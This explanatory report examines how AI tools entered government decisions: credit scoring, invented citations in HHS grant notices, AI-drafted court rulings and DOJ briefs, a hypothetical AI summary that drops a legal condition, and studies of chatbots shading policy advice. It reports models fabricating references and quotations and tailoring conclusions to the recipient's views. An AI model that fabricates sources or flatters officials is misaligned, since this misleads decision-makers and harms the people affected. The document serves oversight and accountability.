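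These applicants, like an asylum applicant on appeal, could win without proving that the tool was at fault, so the same wording could keep appearing in other refusals. An applicant who wants to blame the tool needs evidence linking it to the refusal, and the department may have deleted that evidence. Administrative Law Matters concludes that access-to-information requests and new legislation are more promising ways to learn about such tools than court challenges.

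All the cases that Karas and Asadi survey concern Chinook, so they do not show how the court would treat a refusal drafted by generative AI. The reasons in such a refusal might be fluent and specific to the applicant but wrong.

### When a score counts as the decision

The EU's Court of Justice took a different approach in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked the agency how it had calculated her score, it gave her only a general outline, citing trade secrecy, and said its clients made the lending decisions.

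Article 22 of the EU's data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions authorised by a law that provides safeguards. SCHUFA, a credit-scoring agency, argued in effect that it had only produced a score. The court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the law would leave a gap, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency would have no duty to explain it, although it could.

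Under *Haghshenas*, a judge asks whether the officer's decision was reasonable, while the SCHUFA ruling also requires the judge to ask how much the officer relied on the score. The EU court relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases, and did not set a percentage.

Agreement between scores and decisions is useful evidence of reliance, but it can mislead. Suppose officials refuse 95 of 100 applicants with low scores. The scores made little difference if officials would have refused 93 without seeing them, but accounted for nearly half of the refusals if officials would have refused only 50. An overseer could ask officials to decide a random selection of files without the scores, or compare applicants just above and just below the cut-off. Applicants on either side should be very similar, so a jump in refusals at the cut-off would be strong evidence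 of reliance. Records of what else the officials opened, and how often they overruled the score, would also help.

On this test, DWP's refusals seem fairly hard to challenge, because officials do not see the score. The flag itself is easier to challenge, since no human chooses which requests the model flags. Whether a flag counts as an automated decision would depend on how serious its effects are. A one-day delay might not be enough, but a suspension lasting weeks could be. The SCHUFA ruling does not bind British courts, and the test under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 is instead whether there was "meaningful human involvement" in the decision.

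An overseer would also need basic figures on the flags. DWP withholds from its register entry how often it uses the model, and the 2025 analysis compares refusal rates between groups without giving the rates. Nobody outside the department can work out from those two documents how often a flag ends in refusal.

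## Invented sources in government policy documents

Anyone can check a published policy document that lists its sources, without waiting for the government to release figures, as outsiders had to with the British benefits department's fraud model. On 4 July 2026 a legal assistant looked up seven articles that the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had cited in two funding notices published eleven days earlier. She found only two of them as cited.

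### What HHS required of grantees

Congress has funded the Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program since 2010 and gave it $101 million for 2026. Most of the money goes in grants to local governments, charities and other organisations. By law, three quarters of the grant money must pay for repeating programmes that have "been proven effective through rigorous evaluation" (Tier 1). The rest pays for testing new approaches (Tier 2).

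Judge Christopher Cooper's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia describes the new terms on which HHS invited grant applications on 23 June 2026. Grantees would have to teach "sexual risk avoidance", which means abstinence, and "body literacy", which HHS defined as understanding how a healthy body works. They would also have to tell teenagers about the health risks of contraception and let parents withdraw their children from lessons. HHS barred grantees from "normalizing" sexual activity among minors but did not define the word.

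Three days later HHS cancelled nearly all the grants it had awarded for 2023 to 2028, worth tens of millions of dollars according to HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared for Now* (2026). Planned Parenthood of the Heartland, which runs programmes in Iowa and Nebraska, began laying off staff. King County in Washington State expected most of three years' research to go to waste. Both sued in July, together with Hennepin County in Minnesota and SIECUS, an organisation that promotes sex education.

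### Five citations that did not check out

Kate Talmor, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, described the legal assistant's search in a sworn declaration filed with Democracy Forward's *Plaintiffs' Motion for 5 U.S.C. § 705 Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Democracy Forward is a legal organisation that represents three of the plaintiffs.

| Article as HHS cited it | What the search found |
|---|---|
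| Hall and others on causes of unintended pregnancy, *American Journal of Public Health*, 2012 | No such article in that issue or on Hall's CV |
| Klaus on abstinence and fertility awareness among teenagers, Life Issues Institute, 2004 | Nothing in the institute's online library, and no similar title among Klaus's listed papers |
| Polis and Zabin, "Missed Conception", *Contraception*, 2012 | An article by the same authors with a similar title, in another journal |
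| Manhart and others on overlapping sexual relationships "Among Adolescents", *American Journal of Public Health*, 2011 | An article by Manhart with a similar title about adults aged 18 to 39, in another journal |
| Sinai and others on fertility-based family planning, *Journal of Midwifery & Women's Health*, 2012 | An article with a similar title, in another journal |
| O'Donnell on the definition of health promotion, 2009 | Found as cited |
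| Hebert-Beirne and others on a pelvic health curriculum, 2017 | Found as cited |

The real articles would have given HHS little support for its claims. It cited Manhart's article when discussing adolescents' sexual decisions, although the study covered adults. It cited the Sinai article to support a claim that girls who learn body literacy are more likely to remain abstinent, but the real article reviews how well certain family planning methods work.

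The evidence that the cited article does not exist is stronger for Hall than for Klaus. The journal's index for Hall's supposed issue lists everything in print and online, and the print articles begin at page 388, so an article on pages 1 to 8 could not have been among them. Klaus's article is harder to rule out because a small institute might have printed it as a booklet in 2004 and never put it online. The plaintiffs call both articles "simply made up" in their brief, while Talmor says more cautiously in a declaration that they "appear to be". Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), an unsigned analysis, overstates the case in saying that five of the seven "were not real", since three of those five seem to be garbled versions of real articles.

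### What the court found and ordered

In his 19 August ruling, Cooper wrote that HHS had cited studies that "appear either not to exist or not to support" its claims, and called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He did not find that AI had written the citations or the notices. The plaintiffs had asked him to infer AI use from the errors alone, without a prompt, a draft or a witness from inside HHS.

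Even the judge's view of the sources is provisional, because he ruled early in the case and without the full administrative record. Government lawyers argued in *Defendants' Response to Motion for Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that the notices were reasonable, but that part of their brief does not mention the citations. HHS did not immediately respond when Education Week (2026) asked for comment on the ruling.

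The judge barred HHS from carrying out its new policy, including through the two notices, while the case continues. He did not restore the cancelled grants, and as in the humanities grants case, it was unclear whether an ordinary federal court could do so. Cooper's *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) does not mention AI and leaves HHS free to draft notices with a chatbot, so the headline of Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) is wrong.

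The false citations were also a small part of the case against HHS, which would probably have lost even if every citation had been correct. Cooper discussed the false ones in one passage of a 61-page opinion. He also found that HHS's terms were probably too vague, that it had ignored evidence against abstinence-only teaching, and that it had not explained its change of policy.

In September the two sides were still arguing over a request to hold the programme's money. Georgetown Law's (2026) list of the main filings up to 16 September includes no appeal.

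### How to check a reference list

The legal assistant used only public websites and journal indexes. Anyone can follow much the same steps:

1. Write down each reference and the claim it is meant to support.
2. Search for the exact title and authors. In the HHS case this was enough to confirm the O'Donnell and Hebert-Beirne articles.
3. If nothing matches, open the journal's contents page for the cited volume and issue. Check the title, authors and page numbers.
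4. Look through the authors' own publication lists, and their entries in PubMed (a database of medical research) and Google Scholar. The assistant found the real Polis and Zabin article this way.
5. Read the real article and compare it with the claim.

If all this fails, the checker can ask the supposed author, who will usually know. The checker can also ask the agency for a copy, since an official who relied on a study should be able to produce it.

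Checking seven references is quick, but some policy reports have hundreds. A random sample can still reveal a problem. If 15 of 300 references are false, a sample of 30 has about an 80 percent chance of including at least one false one. If the checker finds one, they can then go through the rest.

The humanities grantees needed nine months and several court orders to learn how an official had used ChatGPT. The HHS check was far faster, but it showed only that the sources were wrong, not how they got into the notices.

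### From an invented source to AI use

A language model can write a convincing reference without looking anything up, because it has learned what references look like. It may combine a real researcher, a plausible title and a respected journal. The Manhart citation fits this pattern. It lists four real researchers and gives a volume, an issue and page numbers, but the journal is wrong, and the title has "Adolescents" where the original had "Urban 18-39-Year-Olds". An official copying a reference carelessly might get the year wrong, but would be much less likely to change the group studied to one that suited the argument.

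Someone may instead have written the references from memory, made them up deliberately or copied them from an advocacy group's leaflet. If the group had used a chatbot, AI would be the origin of the error even though nobody at HHS had used one. There was the same doubt about the invented football match in the West Midlands police report until someone at the force confirmed that it came from Copilot.

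A calculation with assumed numbers shows how strong the inference can be. Suppose officials use AI to help write 30 percent of policy documents. Suppose also that an invented reference appears in 10 percent of the documents written with AI and 1 percent of the others. Out of 1,000 documents:

| | Written with AI | Written without AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one invented reference | 30 | 7 | 37 |
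| No invented references | 270 | 693 | 963 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

An overseer who finds an invented reference can calculate the probability that the authors used AI with Bayes' rule:

P(AI | invented reference) = (0.30 × 0.10) ÷ (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.01) = 0.030 ÷ 0.037 ≈ 0.81

The probability rises from 30 percent to 81 percent. That would justify asking the agency for its drafts and prompts, but the accusation would be wrong in about one case in five.

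The result also depends on how common AI use is. If officials used AI for only 5 percent of documents, an invented reference would raise the probability of AI use to about 34 percent. The starting figure for HHS should probably be higher than average. In *The Trump administration's report on kids' health cites made-up scientific studies*, Smith and Intagliata (2025) reported on NPR that the news site NOTUS had found false citations in the "Make America Healthy Again" report, which came from a commission led by the HHS secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. But those earlier errors might also reflect a general habit of not checking references, which would make the other explanations more likely too.

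Five bad references in one document are stronger evidence than one, but we shouldn't treat them as independent, because one careless author or one bad leaflet could account for all of them.

The absence of invented references is very weak evidence that a document was written without AI. In the example, 270 of the 963 documents without an invented reference (28 percent) were written with AI, compared with 30 percent of all documents.

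### False references in South Africa and Australia

*Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five examples of AI errors that embarrassed governments. In 2026, South Africa's government published a draft national AI policy for public comment. Journalists found that some of the academic articles it cited did not exist. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft and said the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them. The policy never took effect, so the false references did not directly harm anyone outside government, although people who had prepared comments on the draft wasted their time.

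In Australia, the consulting firm Deloitte was paid about A$440,000 to review the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss appointments or other obligations. The employment department published the report in 2025. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model, and refunded the last instalment of its fee.

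The Australian errors reached the public before anyone caught them. No welfare recipient is known to have lost money because of them, and the department said the report's recommendations had not changed. But the report reviewed a system that can stop people's payments. If its analysis had been as unreliable as some of its references, faults in that system could have continued to cost people money.

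The evidence of AI use is strongest for Australia, where the firm admitted it. In South Africa it rests on a minister's explanation, and in the HHS case on an inference from the errors. The HHS case is the only one of the three in which people outside government clearly lost money around the same time, when HHS cancelled their grants. The timing alone does not show whether the false sources had anything to do with the cancellations.

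### Support or decoration

A false source does more damage when an official changes a policy because of it than when the official has already chosen the policy and is looking for studies to put in the footnotes. In the first case, an accurate source might have led to a different decision.

Most of the evidence suggests that HHS had already made up its mind. In July 2025, almost a year before the notices, it told grantees not to "normalize" sexual activity among minors and to let parents opt out. It even used the phrase "body literacy". Grantees had already begun to comply. Simmons-Duffin (2026) reports in *Trump administration abruptly cancels grants for teen pregnancy prevention* that one organisation in Texas revised 11 programmes. HHS's lawyer told Cooper that the change came "because of the incoming administration", and the cancellation letters gave the department's priorities as the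 reason. HHS would almost certainly have cancelled the grants even without the seven footnotes.

Crosscheck puts more weight on where the false citations appeared. The law reserves Tier 1 money for methods that already work, and HHS itself admitted to a "near absence of body literacy education standards nationwide", so Crosscheck argues that the footnotes appeared where HHS needed evidence and had none. This is a fair point about motive, and a ruling in October strengthens it. Another judge had struck down the July 2025 policy, partly because HHS had not explained it, which gave the department a good reason to add some research. But the location of the errors is weaker evidence than Crosscheck suggests, because the notices' footnotes cited only these seven articles and there were no citations elsewhere to compare them with.

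Both accounts can be true. HHS may have chosen body literacy for political reasons and then cited studies to make the choice look lawful. The false sources would then have had little effect on the decision but could still have misled applicants, the panels scoring applications or a less suspicious judge. Dated drafts would show whether HHS settled the requirements before anyone added the footnotes.

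The Australian department said that Deloitte's recommendations had not changed, which also suggests that the false sources were decorative. If removing a report's false sources doesn't change its conclusions, either the conclusions rested on other evidence or nobody reconsidered them.

### What a reference check misses

Some of the most serious criticism of the HHS notices concerned omitted evidence rather than false citations. Cooper found that HHS had not dealt with the evidence that abstinence-only education generally fails to reduce teenage pregnancy. Nobody could have discovered this omission by checking the footnotes, because the missing studies were not cited in them. The plaintiffs relied on Calleen Simon of SIECUS, who knew the research and cited it in her declaration. SIECUS has a position on the issue, and the government had not yet offered evidence in reply. Cooper noted that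 abstinence teaching might still suit some age groups or communities.

HHS also no longer mentioned its own evidence review, which had identified proven programmes for earlier applicants. The plaintiffs noticed this by comparing the new notices with those from 2023.

A real study can also be poor support for a claim. Judging by its title, the Hebert-Beirne article measured what girls knew after a course on pelvic health. Better knowledge does not show that the course prevented any pregnancies. A checker who confirmed only that the article existed would miss this problem.

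Reference checks will also become less useful for detecting AI. If AI tools look up their sources, fewer invented references will appear in documents. Suppose that in the earlier example the share of AI-written documents with an invented reference fell from 10 percent to 1 percent, the same as for documents written without AI. An invented reference would then be no evidence of AI use, and 297 of the 300 AI-written documents would pass the check. Agencies can also use an automated check to find and remove false references before publication, while leaving everything else the AI wrote.

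Selection would remain a problem, because an official who asks an assistant for studies that support body literacy might receive seven real articles and none of the research against it. An expert could find the omission by searching the literature independently. An overseer could check whether the assistant had caused it by repeating the official's request with neutral wording and comparing the two lists, but would need the original prompt.

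## AI-drafted legal work in courts and government legal offices

In a lawsuit, each side pays lawyers to look for mistakes in the other's documents. In 2025 and 2026, American lawyers and judges found invented quotations and court cases in two judges' rulings and in briefs from the Justice Department. Government lawyers also write confidential advice that no opponent reads, so if an assistant summarises it badly, people outside government are much less likely to find out.

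### Two withdrawn rulings

On 30 June 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, ruled in a suit by investors against the drug company CorMedix. Three weeks later the defendants' lawyers wrote to him about errors in the ruling. Grassley (2025), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, listed them in a letter to the judge. The ruling included quotations that do not appear in the decisions it cited, and it misstated the outcomes of other cases. It also attributed to the defendants two statements that nobody alleged they had made, including that CorMedix had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing". These false attributions are the most worrying errors, because such suits usually depend on what a company told its investors.

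On 20 July Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a new state law restricting diversity programmes. According to MeriTalk, his order named parties who were not in the case, misquoted the law and referred to declarations from four people unconnected to the case. The state attorney general's office, which was defending the law, consulted the plaintiffs and asked for a correction two days after the order, the Clarke County Tribune reports. The plaintiffs did not oppose the request, although the order was in their favour.

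Both judges withdrew their rulings within a day of hearing from the lawyers, but neither mentioned AI at the time. Wingate called his mistakes "clerical". Both judges confirmed in October that their staff had used AI, after Grassley asked them directly. Neals (2025) replied that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, without permission and against the judge's policy. Wingate (2025) replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant". In both cases, staff had published an early draft without the usual review.

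The CorMedix ruling stood for 23 days and the Mississippi order for three. According to Grassley, Neals's corrected ruling, issued in August, let the investors' suit go ahead. Wingate said his errors did not affect his core reasoning. This suggests that neither result depended on the false material, but the evidence is limited because a judge who has already published a ruling has a reason to defend it.

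The judges removed the flawed versions from public view. Copies survive as attachments to lawyers' filings, and the courts' clerks must also keep them. Neals wrote in a footnote to his new ruling that the court "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion", but did not mention ChatGPT there. Grassley mistakenly complained that the new ruling did not mention the old one.

Neals has since put his ban on generative AI in writing. Wingate now has a second law clerk review every draft, and staff must attach printed copies of all cited cases. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) had issued interim guidance to all federal courts on 31 July, before Grassley's letters. The office warned against letting AI decide cases and recommended that users verify everything AI produces, but it only asked them to consider whether to disclose that they had used AI. The office does not systematically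 track AI errors in court filings nationally.

### Invented quotations in a government brief

Derence Fivehouse, a retired Air Force colonel, sued the Defense Department because his health insurance no longer covered GLP-1 medicines, which are used for diabetes and weight loss, according to Klemchuk's *More Than a Fine*, a law firm article. In December 2025, Fivehouse asked the court to add documents to the administrative record. A fuller record had helped expose the use of ChatGPT in the humanities grants case. Rudy Renfer, a government lawyer with a 30-year career, opposed the request.

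*Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina, describes the errors in Renfer's brief. The brief cited real decisions but contained invented quotations from them and misstated what they had decided. In one invented quotation, a court dismissed "mere allegations" that a record was incomplete. Another citation referred to page 296 of a decision that ends on page 295. Fivehouse pointed out the errors in his reply.

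Renfer told the court that the error was "clerical in nature" and that he had filed an unfinished draft by mistake. Judge Robert Numbers questioned him under oath in March 2026. Renfer's prepared opening statement still did not mention AI, and he admitted using it only when Numbers went through the false passages with him. He said he had accidentally overwritten his draft and "panicked". Numbers did not believe him, because Renfer had more than a week left before the deadline. The head of Renfer's office told the court that he was hearing about the AI for the first time.

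Numbers publicly reprimanded Renfer, who had already lost his job. He also found that the brief's legal arguments were valid despite the invented quotations, so a court that trusted the quotations might still have reached the right result. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1434* says the court reportedly found similar quotations in other filings that Renfer had signed, so Fivehouse's complaint about one brief may have exposed a wider problem.

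### False citations in detention cases

In another case, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was holding Izzeddin Daghra, although an immigration judge had approved his release on a $35,000 bond. The government appealed, which automatically suspended the bond for up to 90 days. In May 2026, Daghra asked a federal court in Michigan to let him pay the bond.

The government's response cited *Taylor v. Hott*, supposedly a 2018 appeals court decision, to argue that courts could not second-guess such bond decisions. According to Law&Crime's *'Nonexistent case law'*, Judge Hala Jarbou found that the cited page belonged to a dispute about commercial arbitration. She could not find the quotation in any federal case and concluded that generative AI had probably produced the citation.

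Jarbou's July ruling did not rely on the false citation. She dismissed Daghra's petition as moot because the automatic suspension had expired during the lawsuit and the government had agreed to release him if he paid. The suspension had kept him in detention, and nothing in the ruling suggests that the citation prolonged it, although the false case did support an argument against his release, as Techdirt's *DOJ Now Citing Fake AI-Generated Cases To Keep ICE Detainees Locked Up* (2026) says. In late June, Jarbou had noted that he was still in custody and that the government had given no legal basis for holding him. She did not penalise the government's lawyers.

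The evidence of AI use is weaker in a Minnesota case about detainees' access to lawyers and phone calls. The government twice cited a real decision for legal points it does not contain, according to Raw Story's *Legal experts taken aback as judge catches ICE lawyers citing non-existent cases*. Judge Nancy Brasel criticised the citations, but only outside commentators suggested that AI had written the brief. She ruled for the detainees despite the false citations and ordered the government to restore their access.

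On 17 November 2026 the Justice Department's ethics office published findings against two unnamed lawyers. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ watchdog flags own lawyers over AI fabrications, lies to court* (2026) relays the details from Bloomberg Law. One lawyer filed an AI-drafted document with invented quotations and then "knowingly and intentionally" misled a court about it. The description matches Renfer. The other uploaded documents to a public AI tool, in breach of a tribunal's order to protect them. Those documents included employees' medical information, according to Aronberg's *Trump's DOJ Exposes Its Own Lawyers in Embarrassing AI Scandal* (2026). Both lawyers could face professional discipline, according to ABA Journal's *2 DOJ lawyers face potential discipline over AI use* (2026). Neither finding concerns the false citation in Daghra's case.

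### Why opponents and judges find these errors

Renfer had to give his brief to his opponent, Fivehouse, who would benefit from discrediting it and could look up the decisions it cited. The judge could make Renfer answer questions. Opponents can also find omissions, because a lawyer who knows of a decision that hurts the other side's case will tell the court about it. The lawyers needed only to notice a wrong quotation, whether or not they suspected AI.

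These checks depend on people having the time and money to make them. Numbers warned that some judges cannot verify every citation and that some clients cannot afford to have their lawyers do it. Vladeck (2026), in *266. The Attorney General Jumps the Shark (Again)*, reports that people have filed more than 97,000 petitions against immigration detention since January 2025. In November the attorney general told lawyers from other fields, such as antitrust and environmental law, to help answer them. If the government answered all 97,000, one answer in 500 contained a false citation, and opponents or judges caught nine in ten of those, they would catch about 175 and miss about 19.

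When a lawyer uploads confidential documents to an AI assistant, an opponent can't detect it by reading the brief. Opponents also can't check most of what government lawyers write, because it never goes to court. Government lawyers advise officials on whether a policy is lawful, and the officials may shorten that advice several times before a minister sees it. Everyone who reads the result works for the same government and may want the policy to go ahead.

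### A condition that disappears from the advice

Suppose a British ministry wants to end a hardship payment. A government lawyer writes ten pages of advice, concluding that the change is "lawful if applicants are first consulted". An official uses an AI assistant to summarise the advice as part of a longer briefing. Another official then uses the assistant to cut the briefing to one page for the minister.

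| Document | What it says | What an applicant could probably obtain later |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer's advice | "Lawful if applicants are first consulted" | Nothing |
| Briefing | "Lawful, subject to consultation" | A copy with this line blacked out |
| Minister's page | "Legal advice: lawful" | A copy with this line blacked out |
| Letter to applicants | "Your payment will end on 1 May" | The whole letter |

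The first summary is accurate but makes the condition look like a formality, and the second omits the condition. The minister approves the change, and the ministry ends the payment without consulting anyone.

An applicant knows that her payment has stopped and that nobody asked for her views. If the law required consultation, she can challenge the decision on that ground without knowing about the assistant. But she cannot tell whether the lawyer overlooked the duty to consult, the minister chose to ignore it, or the assistant left it out of the minister's page. The ministry's lawyer could probably tell by comparing that page with the advice.

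She would be worse off if the advice had been "lawful if the minister first considers the effect on disabled applicants". People know whether anyone consulted them, but not what a minister considered, so she might never realise she had grounds for a challenge.

The harm also depends on what the minister would have done with an accurate summary. She might have consulted applicants for 12 weeks and then ended the payment anyway. In that case, if 6,000 people were receiving £60 a week, the summary's omission of the condition would have cost them 12 weeks of payments, or £720 each and £4.32 million in total. If their replies would have changed her mind, they lost much more. Earlier drafts might show whether she had been willing to consult, but the ministry could black out the parts that discuss the advice.

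### Why legal advice is confidential

Legal professional privilege is the right to keep communications with a lawyer confidential when their purpose is to get or give legal advice. American lawyers call it attorney-client privilege. It belongs to the client, which in this example is the ministry, and it usually covers internal summaries of the advice as well as the original. English courts will not order a party to disclose privileged advice just because it would help the other side. Freedom of information law, however, requires a British public body to release the advice if the public interest in doing so is strong enough.

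The main argument for privilege is that clients need to be frank with their lawyers. An official who expects to read the advice in a newspaper may not ask whether a plan is legal, or may ask only by phone. The lawyer may leave the plan's weaknesses out of the advice, because opponents could use them in court. Applicants benefit if a minister hears privately that a policy is unlawful and drops it.

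These are good reasons to protect the advice, but they apply less well to an assistant's mistakes. A lawyer has little reason to write less frankly because an inspector might check whether a summary kept the conditions she attached to her advice. Privilege also protects what lawyers and clients tell each other, but not every surrounding fact, so a ministry could normally reveal that an assistant wrote a summary, and when, without revealing the advice.

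Legal privilege does not always prevent disclosure. The judge in the humanities grants case made the government release documents that it had withheld as privileged. A ministry that relies on its legal advice to defend itself in court may also have to disclose that advice.

Using a public chatbot may weaken privilege. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York held in *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026) that privilege did not cover a criminal defendant's exchanges with an AI platform. The ruling does not settle whether privilege covers a government lawyer's exchanges with a secure internal assistant. Akin Gump's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI* (2026) describes an emerging split between courts over whether using public AI tools also removes the separate protection for material prepared for a lawsuit.

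### Checking a summary in confidence

The simplest check is to send the minister's summary to the lawyer before the minister reads it. She knows which conditions matter and would probably notice within a minute that one was missing. She also has a professional reason to object, because the summary presents the conclusion as hers. But if the ministry does this check internally, outsiders get no evidence of how often summaries are wrong.

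An independent inspector could compare a random sample of summaries with the original advice and publish only the number of faults. If 5 percent of summaries dropped an important condition, a sample of 60 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one. The inspector would need legal training and access to every version, including the intermediate briefing. In England, an inspector needs either the ministry's consent or a law that clearly overrides privilege. Sharing the advice in confidence does not normally make it public there, but American courts are more likely to find that an agency gave up its privilege by showing the advice to an outsider.

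An inspector inside the government avoids some of that difficulty but may lack independence. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, staff losses and fear of political retribution have largely sidelined the Justice Department's two internal watchdogs. A future lawyer in Renfer's position might therefore face less internal scrutiny.

If an applicant has already sued, a judge could read the advice and the summaries in private and tell both sides only whether the minister's page left out a condition. American judges can already inspect documents privately in freedom of information cases, and British information tribunals do something similar. But the applicant's lawyer could not argue about documents she had not seen, so the judge would have to find any omission without her help. A court could appoint a separate lawyer to examine the documents on the applicant's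 behalf without showing them to the applicant, as British courts do in some national security cases. That would restore some adversarial checking, but few courts would accept the cost for an ordinary benefits dispute. The applicant would also need some reason to ask for the review, and a blacked-out line is a weak one.

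## Policy and regulations drafted with chatbots

Opponents in a lawsuit can catch a false quotation by looking it up, but policy advice may contain nothing false. An official who asks a chatbot a leading question may get an accurate but one-sided answer, and outsiders who can't see the prompt have only the finished policy to examine. When the United States announced new tariffs in April 2025, many people tried to infer from the policy how it had been drafted.

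### The tariff formula

On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs on goods from dozens of countries. The economist James Surowiecki soon worked out how to reproduce the rates: divide the US trade deficit with a country by US imports from it, then halve the result. If Americans buy $100 billion of goods from a country and sell it $60 billion, the deficit is $40 billion:

tariff = (40 ÷ 100) ÷ 2 = 20 percent

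No country got a tariff rate below 10 percent. The White House objected to Surowiecki's account and published a formula with Greek letters. But Axios' *How to read the White House's tariff formula* (2025) explains that two of the formula's terms, set at 4 and 0.25, multiply to 1 and so don't affect the result.

Users of the social network X then asked chatbots for an "easy" way to solve trade deficits. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok all suggested versions of the same formula, according to a Verge report quoted by Fortune (2025). When Axios tried ChatGPT, the chatbot gave the formula and warned of economic inefficiency and an international backlash.

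The match between the White House's formula and the chatbots' answers is weaker evidence of chatbot use than it seems. Anyone who wants a simple tariff based on trade deficits will probably divide one trade figure by another. The users who asked chatbots for an "easy" method also knew which formula they were looking for. Gizmodo's *Did Trump Use ChatGPT to Determine Disastrous New Tariffs?* points out that chatbots tend to repeat ideas that are common online. The Washington Post's *Inside President Trump's whirlwind decision to blow up global trade* (2025) reports that the formula resembles a method that Peter Navarro, the president's trade adviser, published during Trump's first term, so the White House and the chatbots could both have got it from him.

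The match adds little evidence that an aide used a chatbot to design the tariffs. Suppose the chance of this was 30 percent before considering the match, that a chatbot would suggest this formula nine times in ten, and that a hurried aide without one would choose it six times in ten. By Bayes' rule, the match then raises the probability of chatbot use to only 39 percent, a much smaller increase than an invented reference produced in the earlier example.

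An unusual mistake would be better evidence of chatbot use than a simple ratio. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, found one in the official formula. Its *Trump's Tariff Formula Is Still Wrong* (2025) argues that the 0.25 should have been about 0.95, according to the study the administration cited. Correcting it would have cut the highest tariffs from almost 50 percent to under 14. If chatbots had also supplied 0.25 before the announcement, coincidence would be a poor explanation. But someone may have picked 0.25 simply because it cancels the 4 in the formula.

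Officials gave conflicting accounts of who created the formula. The White House first credited its Council of Economic Advisers, but the council's chairman said "someone else in the administration" had suggested it. Another adviser named the US Trade Representative. The administration denied relying on a chatbot.

The Washington Post later reported that aides from several agencies spent weeks preparing tariff options, many of them more sophisticated than the one Trump personally chose. He settled the final plan less than three hours before the announcement. Herald Business' *New York Times White House reporters publish 'Regime Change'* relays a similar account from a 2026 book by Maggie Haberman and Jonathan Swan, in which Trump works out the rates with Navarro. An aide might still have consulted a chatbot, but Navarro's method was available without one, so the tariffs could easily have been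 the same.

In *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?*, a study for the campaign and research group AlgorithmWatch, Marsh (2026) writes that the administration seems to have applied the chatbots' answers. He also calls the example "admittedly unprovable", which describes the evidence more accurately.

### Asking for ministers' prompts

The prompts of the officials involved would be much better evidence, and journalists have obtained a minister's prompts at least once. After a freedom of information request from New Scientist magazine, the British government released the seven questions that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had put to ChatGPT. They included which podcasts he should appear on, what "digital inclusion" means and why small British businesses were so slow to adopt AI. The last question comes closest to policy, and in asking it Kyle assumed that they were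 slow. The government rejected later requests for broader lists of prompts as "vexatious".

Seven questions are a tiny part of what British officials ask chatbots. In summer 2025 the government's chatbot, Redbox, had more than 6,000 users, who sent it about 30,000 messages a week. By October the government was closing it, partly because many departments could now use Microsoft's Copilot for free.

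AlgorithmWatch tried the same approach in Germany. It asked for the prompts that the chancellor, the digital minister and the research minister had written in their official roles. The digital ministry replied that its minister, Karsten Wildberger, had not used chatbots in that role. But Wildberger had told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often uses chatbots, particularly Claude, for an hour or two a day to structure his thoughts. He said he gives the chatbot unstructured ideas, asks it to organise them and add two or three more, thinks about the answer and tries again, usually four or five times.

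The ministry's reply might be true in a narrow sense, if it regards this as private thinking or if he uses a personal account. As Marsh argues, though, it is hard to see how a digital minister's thinking about his work could fall outside his job. The research ministry gave a similar answer about its minister, Dorothee Bär. The chancellor's office's reply was still overdue when Marsh published his study in April 2026.

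Outsiders learned about Wildberger's habit because he mentioned it in an interview. The chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said in a speech that he had tried an AI tool on a planned pension law. He called what it offered "astonishing", "even down to specific wording", but gave no details of the tool. Neither man's remarks show whether a chatbot changed any policy. A ministry's refusal or denial shows even less, because the ministry may define official use narrowly or may not have asked the minister.

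### Changing the politician or the source

Marsh and his colleague Michele Loi could not get real prompts from most officials, so they wrote some that officials might use. They then varied details such as the minister's name, the source of an argument or the phrasing, and compared the answers.

In one example, the prompt described a policy analyst who had to answer two emails before a parliamentary hearing on AI regulation. One came from the office of Saskia Esken of the centre-left SPD, and the other from the office of Merz, who leads the centre-right CDU. Both offices asked what the evidence most strongly supported and said they wanted to acknowledge uncertainties. The model wrote to Esken's office that the evidence favoured strong regulation, and to Merz's office that it favoured caution. It labelled both answers "Medium confidence".

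Marsh attributes the reversal to the change of politician, but the emails also expressed different opinions. Esken's office wrote that it supported strong regulation and worried about powerful companies, while Merz's office worried about the cost of complying with the rules. The prompt also told the model to be as helpful as possible to each recipient. The model may have responded to the stated opinions and ignored the names. A true paired test would keep the emails identical and swap only the names.

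The result still matters for real offices, because officials usually know what their minister thinks and may include it in a prompt. Some official guidance and training Marsh reviewed encourages them to add context, such as the name of the minister who will read the answer. That context can make an answer more relevant, but it can also bias it toward the minister's existing view. A fact-checker would find nothing wrong with either reply, since there are real arguments on both sides.

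In the second example, the researchers asked a model to rate the strength of an argument for nuclear power from 0 to 1. The rating was 0.78 when they attributed the argument to KOF, an economic research institute at the university ETH Zurich, but 0.58 when they attributed the same words to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. The model's stated reason was that the foundation was very unlikely to hold such a view.

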